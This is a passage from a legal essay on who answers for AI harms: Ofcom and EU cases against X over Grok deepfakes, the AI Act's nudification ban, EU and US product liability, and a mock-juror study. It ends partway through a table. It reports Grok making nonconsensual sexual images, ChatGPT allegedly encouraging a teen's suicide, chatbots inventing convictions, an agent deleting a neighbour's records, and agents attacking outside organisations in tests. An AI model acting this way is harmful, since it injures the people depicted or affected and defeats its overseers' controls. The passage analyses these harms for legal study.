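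A takedown request cannot change the model that generated the content. The copyright procedure has some effect on future conduct, because a host that wants the safe harbour must close the accounts of repeat infringers, but the Take It Down Act does not require a platform to suspend anyone. After the platform removes the first deepfake, the classmate can use the same tool and photograph to make a slightly different picture. Because the new picture is not an identical copy of anything she has reported, she has to find and report it, which starts a new 48-hour period.

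## Duty of care: what regulators' files show

The duties of care in Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, apply before a user asks an AI tool for a picture. A takedown request deals with one picture after somebody has found it. The duties also make companies keep records that a regulator can demand.

### What companies have to write down

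Under the Online Safety Act, a service on which users share content must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will encounter illegal material there. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists the duties that follow. The company must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, including intimate image abuse. It must also minimise how long such content stays online, remove it swiftly once told about it, and deal with complaints. It must make a new assessment before any significant change to the service and keep a written record of each assessment.

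The Act treats a company that adopts the measures in an Ofcom code of practice as complying with the safety duty they relate to. A company that chooses other measures must record which recommended ones it left out and how its own meet the duty. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate images and deepfakes in place. This use of codes resembles Rule C in the worked example on safeguards, with Ofcom writing the approved list. It avoids one weakness of Rule C because following a code doesn't count as complying with the duty to assess risk. A platform that followed every measure in the code would still break the law if it added an image generator that the code did not anticipate and failed to assess it.

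The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X. These platforms must assess "systemic" risks, such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must reduce the risks they find, pay an independent firm for a yearly audit, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The DSA also has codes of conduct, but following one counts only as a point in the company's favour.

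Regulators can demand information that a company does not volunteer. Ofcom can interview staff, enter premises and commission an expert report at the company's expense, and it is a crime to knowingly give it false information in response to its demands. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a misleading answer. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. For the second fine, Ofcom had to prove only that it had asked and received no reply. A developer that fears only lawsuits can save money by deleting its logs, but under these laws missing records can themselves be a breach.

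### What the regulator still has to prove

The regulator bears the burden of persuasion. Ofcom issues a provisional notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has breached a duty. The company replies, and Ofcom may confirm the decision only if it is satisfied that the breach happened. If the company appeals, a tribunal asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, so the company then has to show an error. The European Commission follows similar steps: preliminary findings, a written reply, a decision and an appeal to the EU courts.

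A claimant normally has to prove five facts, but the regulator mainly has to prove one, fault, which here means an inadequate assessment or inadequate measures. It does not have to show that a filter would have stopped a particular image, or put a figure on the student's distress. But a company still has plenty of room to dispute what "sufficient" and "proportionate" mean.

The Online Safety Act also sets a low standard for deciding that a post is illegal. A platform must treat a post as illegal if there are reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the offender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. A prosecutor would have to prove the same elements beyond reasonable doubt. For a post by a bot, the platform considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control it. American defamation claimants,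 by contrast, have struggled to find anyone at a company whose state of mind counts.

Ofcom does not award compensation, and the Online Safety Act gives the student no right to sue for a breach of the safety duties. The DSA lets users of a service claim compensation for loss caused by a breach, but she would have to prove the breach, the loss and the link between them, and she may not count as a user if she has no account. If the Commission found a breach, she might not have to prove the breach herself, which is the hardest part, because national courts may not contradict the Commission's decisions. But the Commission can also close a case by accepting commitments, which leaves her no finding to rely on. It did this with Meta over its reporting and complaints systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal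 content*.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, after reports that people were using the Grok account to undress women and children in photographs. It asked for a response by 9 January, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later X said it had taken measures to stop the account from making intimate images, but Ofcom continued its investigation.

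Ofcom has collected two kinds of evidence. It sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case, and more followed. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom also announced tests for February and March, which its researchers would run using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. An ordinary victim cannot get the information Ofcom requested from X without a lawsuit. She could try to run similar tests herself, but in Britain she would risk committing an offence by asking for the pictures.

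On 14 October Ofcom reported that unverified accounts could still access pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok, and that X had fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties concerning children without making findings, and said it would concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints. After nine months it had issued no provisional notice, and it promised another update before the end of the year. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters had reported that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented.

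Nine months is a long time for a victim, but it is not long by the standards of litigation. The civil suits against xAI also began in January and have mostly produced rulings on procedure. In the case of the pornography problem, regulation led X to repair, within weeks or months, a fault that outsiders might not have found. But because Ofcom made no finding, the public record contains little that a claimant could use.

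If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site in Britain. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocking routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

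### The Commission and the report that X may not have written

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Earlier that month, it had ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order matters because a company can delete files before investigators know they exist.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them. The second question should be much easier to decide, since X either sent a report or did not. The remaining argument would be whether the launch was important enough to require one.

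The annual reports don't help X. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle read all three and found that none of them assessed Grok (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" and still rated its spread as low risk. X could reply that a separate company develops the chatbot, but Vergnolle argues that Grok belongs in the assessment because each of its three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it. That seems right for the account that posted altered photographs under other people's posts, whether or not it holds for the separate app.

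In a lawsuit, a missing document normally hurts the claimant who needed it, but here it may be the regulator's best evidence. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, though, and its earlier case against X suggests how long that can take. It opened that case in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later over matters such as its paid blue ticks. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to reverse the violations, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. The process took 31 months, and at the same pace the Grok case would end in August 2028.

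### Chatbots that answer one person

Suppose the classmate asks Grok for the picture in a private session in its own app, not in a public reply on X. Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot if it interacts with one user at a time, doesn't search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. When the Act does apply to a chatbot, it generally excludes images made without a web search, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users. For pornographic images, the duty is to check viewers' ages, which would keep children from seeing the student's picture but would not stop someone from making it.

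Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating part of what Ofcom cannot. On 3 February it opened an investigation into whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful altered images. Data protection law applies to the student's photograph whether or not anybody shares the result. The British government said it would look at how the law should treat chatbots.

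The Act helps the other two victims even less. It covers content that amounts to a criminal offence, and defamation is not a crime in England, so it does not cover a chatbot's false statement that the citizen has a conviction. It also excludes intellectual property offences, so it does not help the illustrator. The DSA defines illegal content more widely, as anything that breaks EU or national law, so either of them could report a post on a social network. But the DSA regulates services that carry or index other people's material, and a chatbot that writes its own answers does not clearly fit that description.

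### Checking consent before publication

In 2018 somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the decision because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement and had removed it promptly.

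In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in *Russmedia*, that the protection for hosts is no defence to a breach of data protection law. It held Russmedia jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms allowed it to copy, alter and pass on whatever users posted. A marketplace in that position must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures to make it harder for other sites to copy such advertisements. These duties apply even if the information is false, as it was here.

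The ruling moves the burden of proof on consent away from the victim. The advertiser has to prove consent to the marketplace, and the marketplace has to be able to show that it checked. Under data protection law, the woman can also claim compensation, which neither Ofcom nor the Commission can award her. With an identity check, the site would also know who had posted the picture, which many victims of deepfakes cannot find out.

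How far this reaches beyond marketplaces is uncertain. Much of the reasoning fits social networks, which also give themselves broad rights over what users post, but they handle far more posts than a classifieds site and most of those posts are not advertisements. Not every fabricated nude is clearly information about a person's sex life. Critics object that a site can find the sensitive posts only by checking every post, and EU law forbids general monitoring duties. The judges answered that complying with data protection law does not amount to general monitoring, but that does not explain how a site is supposed to find sensitive posts without scanning all of them. A cautious site may refuse anything about sex or health from users who won't identify themselves.

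### The AI Act's ban on nudification systems

Platform law covers the spread of a picture, and the EU's AI Act now covers the system that made it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to ban AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

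According to the regulation's introductory notes, a company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if it intended the system to make such images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The notes' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

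An authority can investigate much of this from outside by entering requests and checking the results. If the banned images keep appearing, the company will in practice have to produce evidence that its safeguards were adequate, although the authority still has to establish the breach. It is harder to say how reliable a safeguard has to be. If a tool refuses 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one picture. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle the point, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

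The ban treats consent differently from the Minnesota law. A company that offers a tool intended for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent from the person shown. A patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction can therefore use such a tool lawfully, and the company has to keep evidence that she agreed. The ban is also narrower than Minnesota's because it does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. This matters for Grok, since the bikini image of the woman from South Carolina would probably be lawful.

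The ban probably doesn't cover the classmate, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use a system for private purposes. He has to answer to the criminal law instead. The Act also doesn't give the student a claim for damages. She has to rely on whatever protection national law gives to privacy, dignity and the right to her own image, and she may be able to cite a breach of the ban there or in a product liability suit. She can also complain to the Commission's AI Office about a system the office supervises, such as one built into X.

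### Marks that show where a picture came from

The AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, require companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must also label it. Systems on sale before 2 August had until 2 December to add the marks, and fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

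A mark would give the student evidence of the first of the five facts, that software rather than a camera made the picture. If the mark also identified the company, she would know whom to sue or whose logs to demand. But the Act requires the mark to show only that the content is artificial, so it need not identify the company or the user. Marks in the file's metadata disappear when somebody takes a screenshot, while marks in the pixels survive more editing. If the classmate runs a published model on his laptop, it may add no mark, or he may remove the code that adds one.

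A missing mark therefore proves very little. A court that treated unmarked pictures as genuine would harm the victims whose abusers took the most care to hide the pictures' origin.

| | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act | Data protection law after *Russmedia* | AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must be able to show | Its risk assessments and the measures it took | The same, plus annual audits if it is very large | That it checked identity or consent before publishing sensitive data | Working safeguards, and consent if the tool is for intimate images |
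| What the authority must establish | The assessment or the measures fell short | The same | The company broke the regulation | The system was meant for such images, or predictably makes them without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of revenue | 6% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| What the harmed person can claim | Nothing under the Act | Compensation, if she is a user and proves breach, loss and link | Compensation, if she proves damage and its link to a breach | Nothing under the Act; national claims remain |

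### Over-removal, paperwork and capacity

A duty of care, like the 48-hour rule for intimate images, gives platforms a reason to remove too much. That reason is weaker than under a rule with a penalty for each item, because Ofcom and the Commission judge the system as a whole, so one wrong decision should not bring a fine. Both laws also protect uploaders better than the Take It Down Act does. Under the DSA, platforms have to give reasons for a removal, hear an appeal and accept referral to an outside dispute body. Nobody seems to have measured whether duties of care lead to more wrongful removals than notices do.

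AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that campaigns on automated systems, raised a similar worry about the AI Act's ban. It argued in April that the ban should cover only systems that make it easy to produce such images and lack adequate safeguards, and that open-source developers who take proper precautions should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. The final text meets much of this request. General-purpose tools need only reasonable safeguards, and what a developer should do about misuse depends partly on how it released its model. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so this concession also leaves the student with little protection against open-weight models.

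The objection that companies will comply only on paper has better support. None of X's three annual reports mentioned the feature that caused the scandal. But a regulator can use a company's reports as evidence. On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated likenesses of public figures. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's first four annual assessments had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged. Meta can still contest the finding.

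Meta wrote the risk down and the Commission is holding that against it, while X left Grok out and nothing has happened to it yet. If companies turn out to fare better by omitting risks than by disclosing them, their lawyers will advise them to write vaguer reports. The Commission could prevent this by treating an unassessed feature as at least as serious as an assessed risk that the company ignored. The problem extends to the AI Act, because the assessment of an AI system built into a very large platform starts from the platform's DSA reports. Under the amending regulation, authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

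Regulators' capacity to enforce the rules is the weakest point. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the nudification ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had drawn 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge a ban, and the Commission has already sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they stop such tools from spreading. App stores and advertising networks are easier to find than the sites' owners. But many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the AI Office of Ireland, which shares responsibility for enforcement there, was only five months old when the ban took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will achieve more than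 vigorous enforcement of the existing ones, and notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

Fines deter only companies that think they might have to pay them. If a small company thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance of the £18 million maximum under the Online Safety Act, it has a reason to spend up to £360,000 on safeguards, even if few of its victims would sue. An anonymous operator abroad who puts the chance at zero has no reason to spend anything. Regulation therefore works best on the same companies that are worth suing, but regulators can get their records long before a claimant would reach discovery. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A regulator can ask for a staffing figure like that in its first letter.

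## Developer liability: product law, presumptions and how jurors divide fault

Fines under platform law go to the state, so a victim who wants money from a model's developer has to sue. In the European Union, such suits will soon rely on the strict liability rules of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which treat the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

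A chatbot already on sale stays under the previous directive, from 1985, until its developer substantially modifies it. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. A developer that foresaw an upgrade in that assessment can therefore argue that the old law still applies. That argument probably won't work for long, because developers keep replacing their models and it is hard to argue that a new model is the same product.

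### What counts as damage, and as a product

The claimant has to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so the disclaimers that helped OpenAI defend itself against Mark Walters should count for less. But a claimant cannot prove a defect merely by pointing to a better product or a later update.

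Article 6 limits damage to death, personal injury, property damage, and loss of data that the victim did not use for work. The directive's recitals (explanatory notes) describe psychological injury as harm that a doctor has certified, affects the victim's general health and could require treatment.

With such a diagnosis, the student can claim her therapy costs and lost earnings, and compensation for her suffering where national law allows it. The citizen could do the same if the false conviction made him clinically depressed. He could not claim for the job offer, which is pure economic loss, or for his reputation, which Article 6 does not mention. The illustrator has no claim, because copying a drawing does not damage it and lost commissions are also pure economic loss.

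Second, the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, along with the content of digital files such as e-books and media files. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The EU Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old directive in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who suffered a toxic reaction had no product claim against the publisher.

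The reply is that the product is the model, not the sentence it writes. The new directive's recitals make a manufacturer liable for harm when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, a description that fits a chatbot better than a newspaper. The horseradish column was the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot composes its answer on request, using software that the company controls. This seems right, and the line is easier to draw in the student's case, because the picture is a media file but the tool that made it is software. No court has yet ruled on this distinction under the directive.

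### Disclosure and the presumptions

Article 9 requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile existing records into a new document, and the judge can require a version that a non-specialist can understand. This is a considerable change in countries such as Germany, where civil courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

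The student's right to disclosure has limits. The company can also ask her for evidence, which could include her medical records. National law still decides what third parties must hand over, so she may not get upload records from the social network where the picture appeared. The company has to disclose only what it holds, which excludes any logs it has deleted.

The directive's presumption about missing logs will seldom help claimants, because it covers only logging that the law requires. The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, but not normally ordinary chatbots or image tools. A developer that keeps no record of prompts may therefore be better off than one that keeps complete records, unless a national court draws its own inference from the missing records.

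Article 10 contains the presumptions. The company can rebut every one of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Would it help the student? |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Yes, if it holds logs or test results and refuses to produce them |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this damage | A defect | Perhaps, if the tool breaches the AI Act's ban on nudification systems and the court treats the ban as such a requirement |
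| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | A defect | Probably not, because the tool did what the classmate asked |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Yes, since psychological injury is a typical result of a sexual deepfake |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Yes, if she can show that a defect is likely |

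The recitals make the third presumption harder to use for deepfakes because they describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Requesting a sexual deepfake of a classmate is predictable, but it is unlawful in many countries.

The last presumption matters most for AI. A claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model works. How much this helps her depends on where she lives. A German judge normally has to be practically certain of a fact, so it helps her a lot to have to show only that a defect is "likely". An Irish judge already decides on the balance of probabilities, which may be much the same standard as "likely".

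The directive mainly makes it easier to prove defect and causation. None of the presumptions covers which company's tool made the picture, so the student still has to prove that, and she needs some evidence of it before her claim is plausible enough for disclosure. Identifying the company is the problem that most often defeats deepfake victims.

### What the company can say in its defence

Under Article 11 the company has to prove any defence it relies on. One defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but the company cannot use it if the defect lies in software it still controls, as with any chatbot on its own servers. Another is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. This second defence looks hopeless for invented convictions or nudified photographs,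 which the whole industry has known about for years, although it might work for a new kind of failure. National governments may remove this second defence for particular types of product.

A developer whose model another company has built into an app can escape liability by proving that the app's design or the other company's instructions caused the defect. Otherwise the two are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from either. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. The student therefore has no claim under the directive if a hobbyist published the image model and the classmate ran it on his laptop, but a business that builds the same model into a paid app is liable for its defects.

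Article 13 is the most useful rule for the student. It prevents the company from reducing its damages by arguing that a third party, here the classmate, contributed to the harm. Only the student's own fault can reduce them, and posting an ordinary photograph is hardly a fault. The company will argue that the classmate bypassed reasonable safeguards, so its tool was not defective.

National legislatures cannot go further and reverse the burden of proof in these claims, because the directive forbids stricter or looser national rules within its scope. They can still change their ordinary fault law, under which the citizen would have to sue.

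### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people with such fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the directive would have let courts compel AI providers to disclose evidence and introduced a conditional presumption of causation.

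Under the proposal, a claimant had to show that the company had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused her loss. The court would then presume a causal link between the breach and the output unless the company disproved it. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The disclosure orders covered only high-risk systems.

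This would have helped the citizen somewhat, because national fault law can cover harm to reputation. He would not have had to prove that a better filter would have stopped the false claim of a conviction. But he would still have had to prove that the company was careless, which Walters failed to do, and he would have had no new right to see its files.

The proposal had little support. According to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's own consumer protection committee called it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text because it expected no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A spokesperson confirmed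 the decision that summer, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, and the Commission officially withdrew the proposal in October.

The European Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global rules for AI, and the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, said withdrawing the directive was a big mistake and asked for it back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet and said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Commission did not offer a new proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the reluctance of national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the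 new product liability rules, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gives the better answer to Síkela. He told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes. The comparison is effective, but it fits victims of injury or property damage, whom the new directive already covers. The directive does not cover damage to the citizen's reputation or the illustrator's lost commissions, so the useful reform would be to extend the kinds of damage covered or make fault easier to prove.

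A revived directive may not do this. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers the testing and development of AI, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the renewed interest to incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. A law designed for hacked businesses might do little for a person defamed by a chatbot.

### Suing over the design in the United States

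American claimants have to rely on state product law, which judges developed for physical goods. A design-defect claim asks whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, so the claimant does not need evidence of carelessness, as she might in negligence. In many states, however, she must show that the company could have used a reasonable safer design, which usually requires an expert witness.

California goes further. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The state's supreme court shifted the burden because the evidence on those points is mostly technical and the manufacturer has it.

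The *Barker* rule could matter in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. If the rule applies, OpenAI would have to justify a design that let those conversations continue. It can first argue that the rule doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

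In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother made a similar claim after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech. She also kept Google in the case because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology knowing the risks. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

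Section 230 is another obstacle, but plaintiffs have begun to get around it by suing over design. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about harm to a young social media user, a California judge held that the statute protects publishing decisions but not design decisions, such as beauty filters and weak age checks. The jury found against Meta and Google and awarded $6 million, including punitive damages. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sees in this and similar rulings a general move towards holding AI companies responsible, but notes that federal appeals courts still disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms.

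The distinction between design and publishing is less useful to the citizen, who is complaining about a sentence. *Bouck v. Meta* matters more to him. In that March 2026 ruling, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence over advertisements that its AI tools had allegedly helped to write by reworking text the advertisers supplied. If a company can lose its protection by reworking someone else's text, it has a weak claim to protection for an answer its own model wrote. But this was one trial court's ruling on allegations alone, and the judge later dismissed the case on other grounds, so an appeals court may never consider the point.

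Even a claimant who clears these obstacles may find that product law does not fit the injury. *Garcia* and *Raine* both concerned a death, whereas the student's distress may not count as an injury. The citizen could not avoid defamation law by calling a false sentence a design defect, because under *Gertz* the Constitution bars defamation liability without fault. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that are really about copying, so the illustrator could not bring a product claim.

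The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such. It would also create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill has not become law and will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A presumption of defect and a common fund

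Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, published his proposal in the journal PNAS on 30 October 2026. He has given expert evidence in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. He argues that responsibility should follow the choices people make when they build and use a model. Before a model can learn anything, people choose the objective it will optimise. Others then choose the training data, the product and its safeguards, the prompts, and how closely to watch the results.

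Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's manufacturer chooses the odds, though not the result of any particular roll. A developer likewise chooses the process that makes a harmful sentence possible, so it cannot escape responsibility by saying that nobody picked that sentence. This is a good answer to the argument that a false statement has no author, but it does not show how much each person in the chain should pay. Hilbert also accepts that existing law needs strengthening.

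His first reform would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This would help the citizen a lot. Everyone in the industry knows that chatbots invent facts about people, so this harm is foreseeable, and the company would have to open its own files to explain why it had no better filter.

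Almost every kind of harm from a chatbot is now foreseeable, so the condition would exclude very little. Another design, such as one that refuses to discuss named people, would also nearly always have reduced the risk, so the outcome would depend on what counts as "reasonable". The European presumption for difficult cases is narrower because the claimant must first show that a defect is likely. In the United States, a presumption of fault in defamation cases would also be open to constitutional challenge.

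Hilbert's second reform deals with harm that several companies may have contributed to. He suggests three American models. Under toxic-waste cleanup law, each company that contributed is liable unless it proves how small its share was. Vaccine manufacturers pay a tax on every dose into a fund that compensates injured patients with the help of presumptions about causation. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool. He presents such funds as an addition to lawsuits, not a replacement.

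A compensation fund would help deepfake victims who cannot find out which tool made the picture, or who cannot recover money from either the abuser or the toolmaker. The European product liability directive already allows governments to set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when nobody liable can pay, preferably without using public money. But a fund would need a way to check claims, because someone could make a sexual deepfake of himself and seek compensation for it. Vaccine claims are easier to check because the patient has a medical record of the dose.

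A flat levy would also weaken developers' incentive to install safeguards. In the earlier worked example, a $40,000 safeguard prevented $100,000 of harm. If ten developers of equal size shared the cost of all harm equally, a developer that installed the safeguard would save only $10,000 in contributions, so it would have no financial reason to do so. The levy would have to be lower for companies with good safeguards, or the fund would need the right to recover its payments from the company responsible. Either remedy brings back the questions of proof that a fund is meant to avoid, although a fund with its own investigators could answer them more easily than a victim can.

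### How mock jurors divided the blame

For cases that stay in court, Hilbert would divide responsibility by the ordinary comparative-fault rules, under which American juries assign each party a percentage of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people divide fault when one apparent wrongdoer is a machine that cannot be sued.

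They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After training in what counts as legal fault, each person judged two of four invented cases, always with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared fake recordings of her begging for rescue. An unknown scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her. The police could not tell whether the recording came from the AI tool or from other software.
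- A man with kidney disease followed an AI diet that a friend had given him, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and also took the friend's advice to fast. The fasting put him in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained its model on the file, the model reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the author lost his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

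The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide fault among the other three. In the third, participants learned the rules that convert percentages of fault into payments, then divided fault again while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

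In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases (36 per cent) blamed the AI in at least one. Participants blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They gave it some blame in about 40 per cent of answers about the leaked novel and 37 per cent about the deleted records, but in only 16 per cent about the fake kidnapping and under 10 per cent about the diet. People who thought of their everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

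In the second phase, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) moved some of its share to the victim or the user. It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. One might have expected the company to absorb the AI's share, as an employer is liable for an employee's mistakes.

That figure overstates the problem if the company has no special duty to answer for the machine. If a juror scales up everyone else's share in proportion, the victim and the user automatically receive part of the machine's share. The victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), or about 7 per cent of all the answers that passed the checks. Which figure matters depends on whether the law should treat the AI's conduct as the company's own. The law probably should if the company trained the model,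 runs it and profits from it.

The answers of three participants who judged the leaked novel show how much money is at stake. All three first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The last two columns show what the author would receive under their second answers.

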